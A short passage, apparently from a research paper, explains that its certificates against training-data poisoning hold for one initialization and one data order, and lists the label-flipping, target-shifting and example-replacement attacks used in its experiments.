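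Each certificate applies to one set of starting values and one order of the training examples, so a developer who reshuffles the pool needs a new certificate. The formulation covers clean-label attacks if the developer sets the permitted label change to zero, but in the experiments the attacker flipped labels, shifted numerical targets or replaced whole examples.
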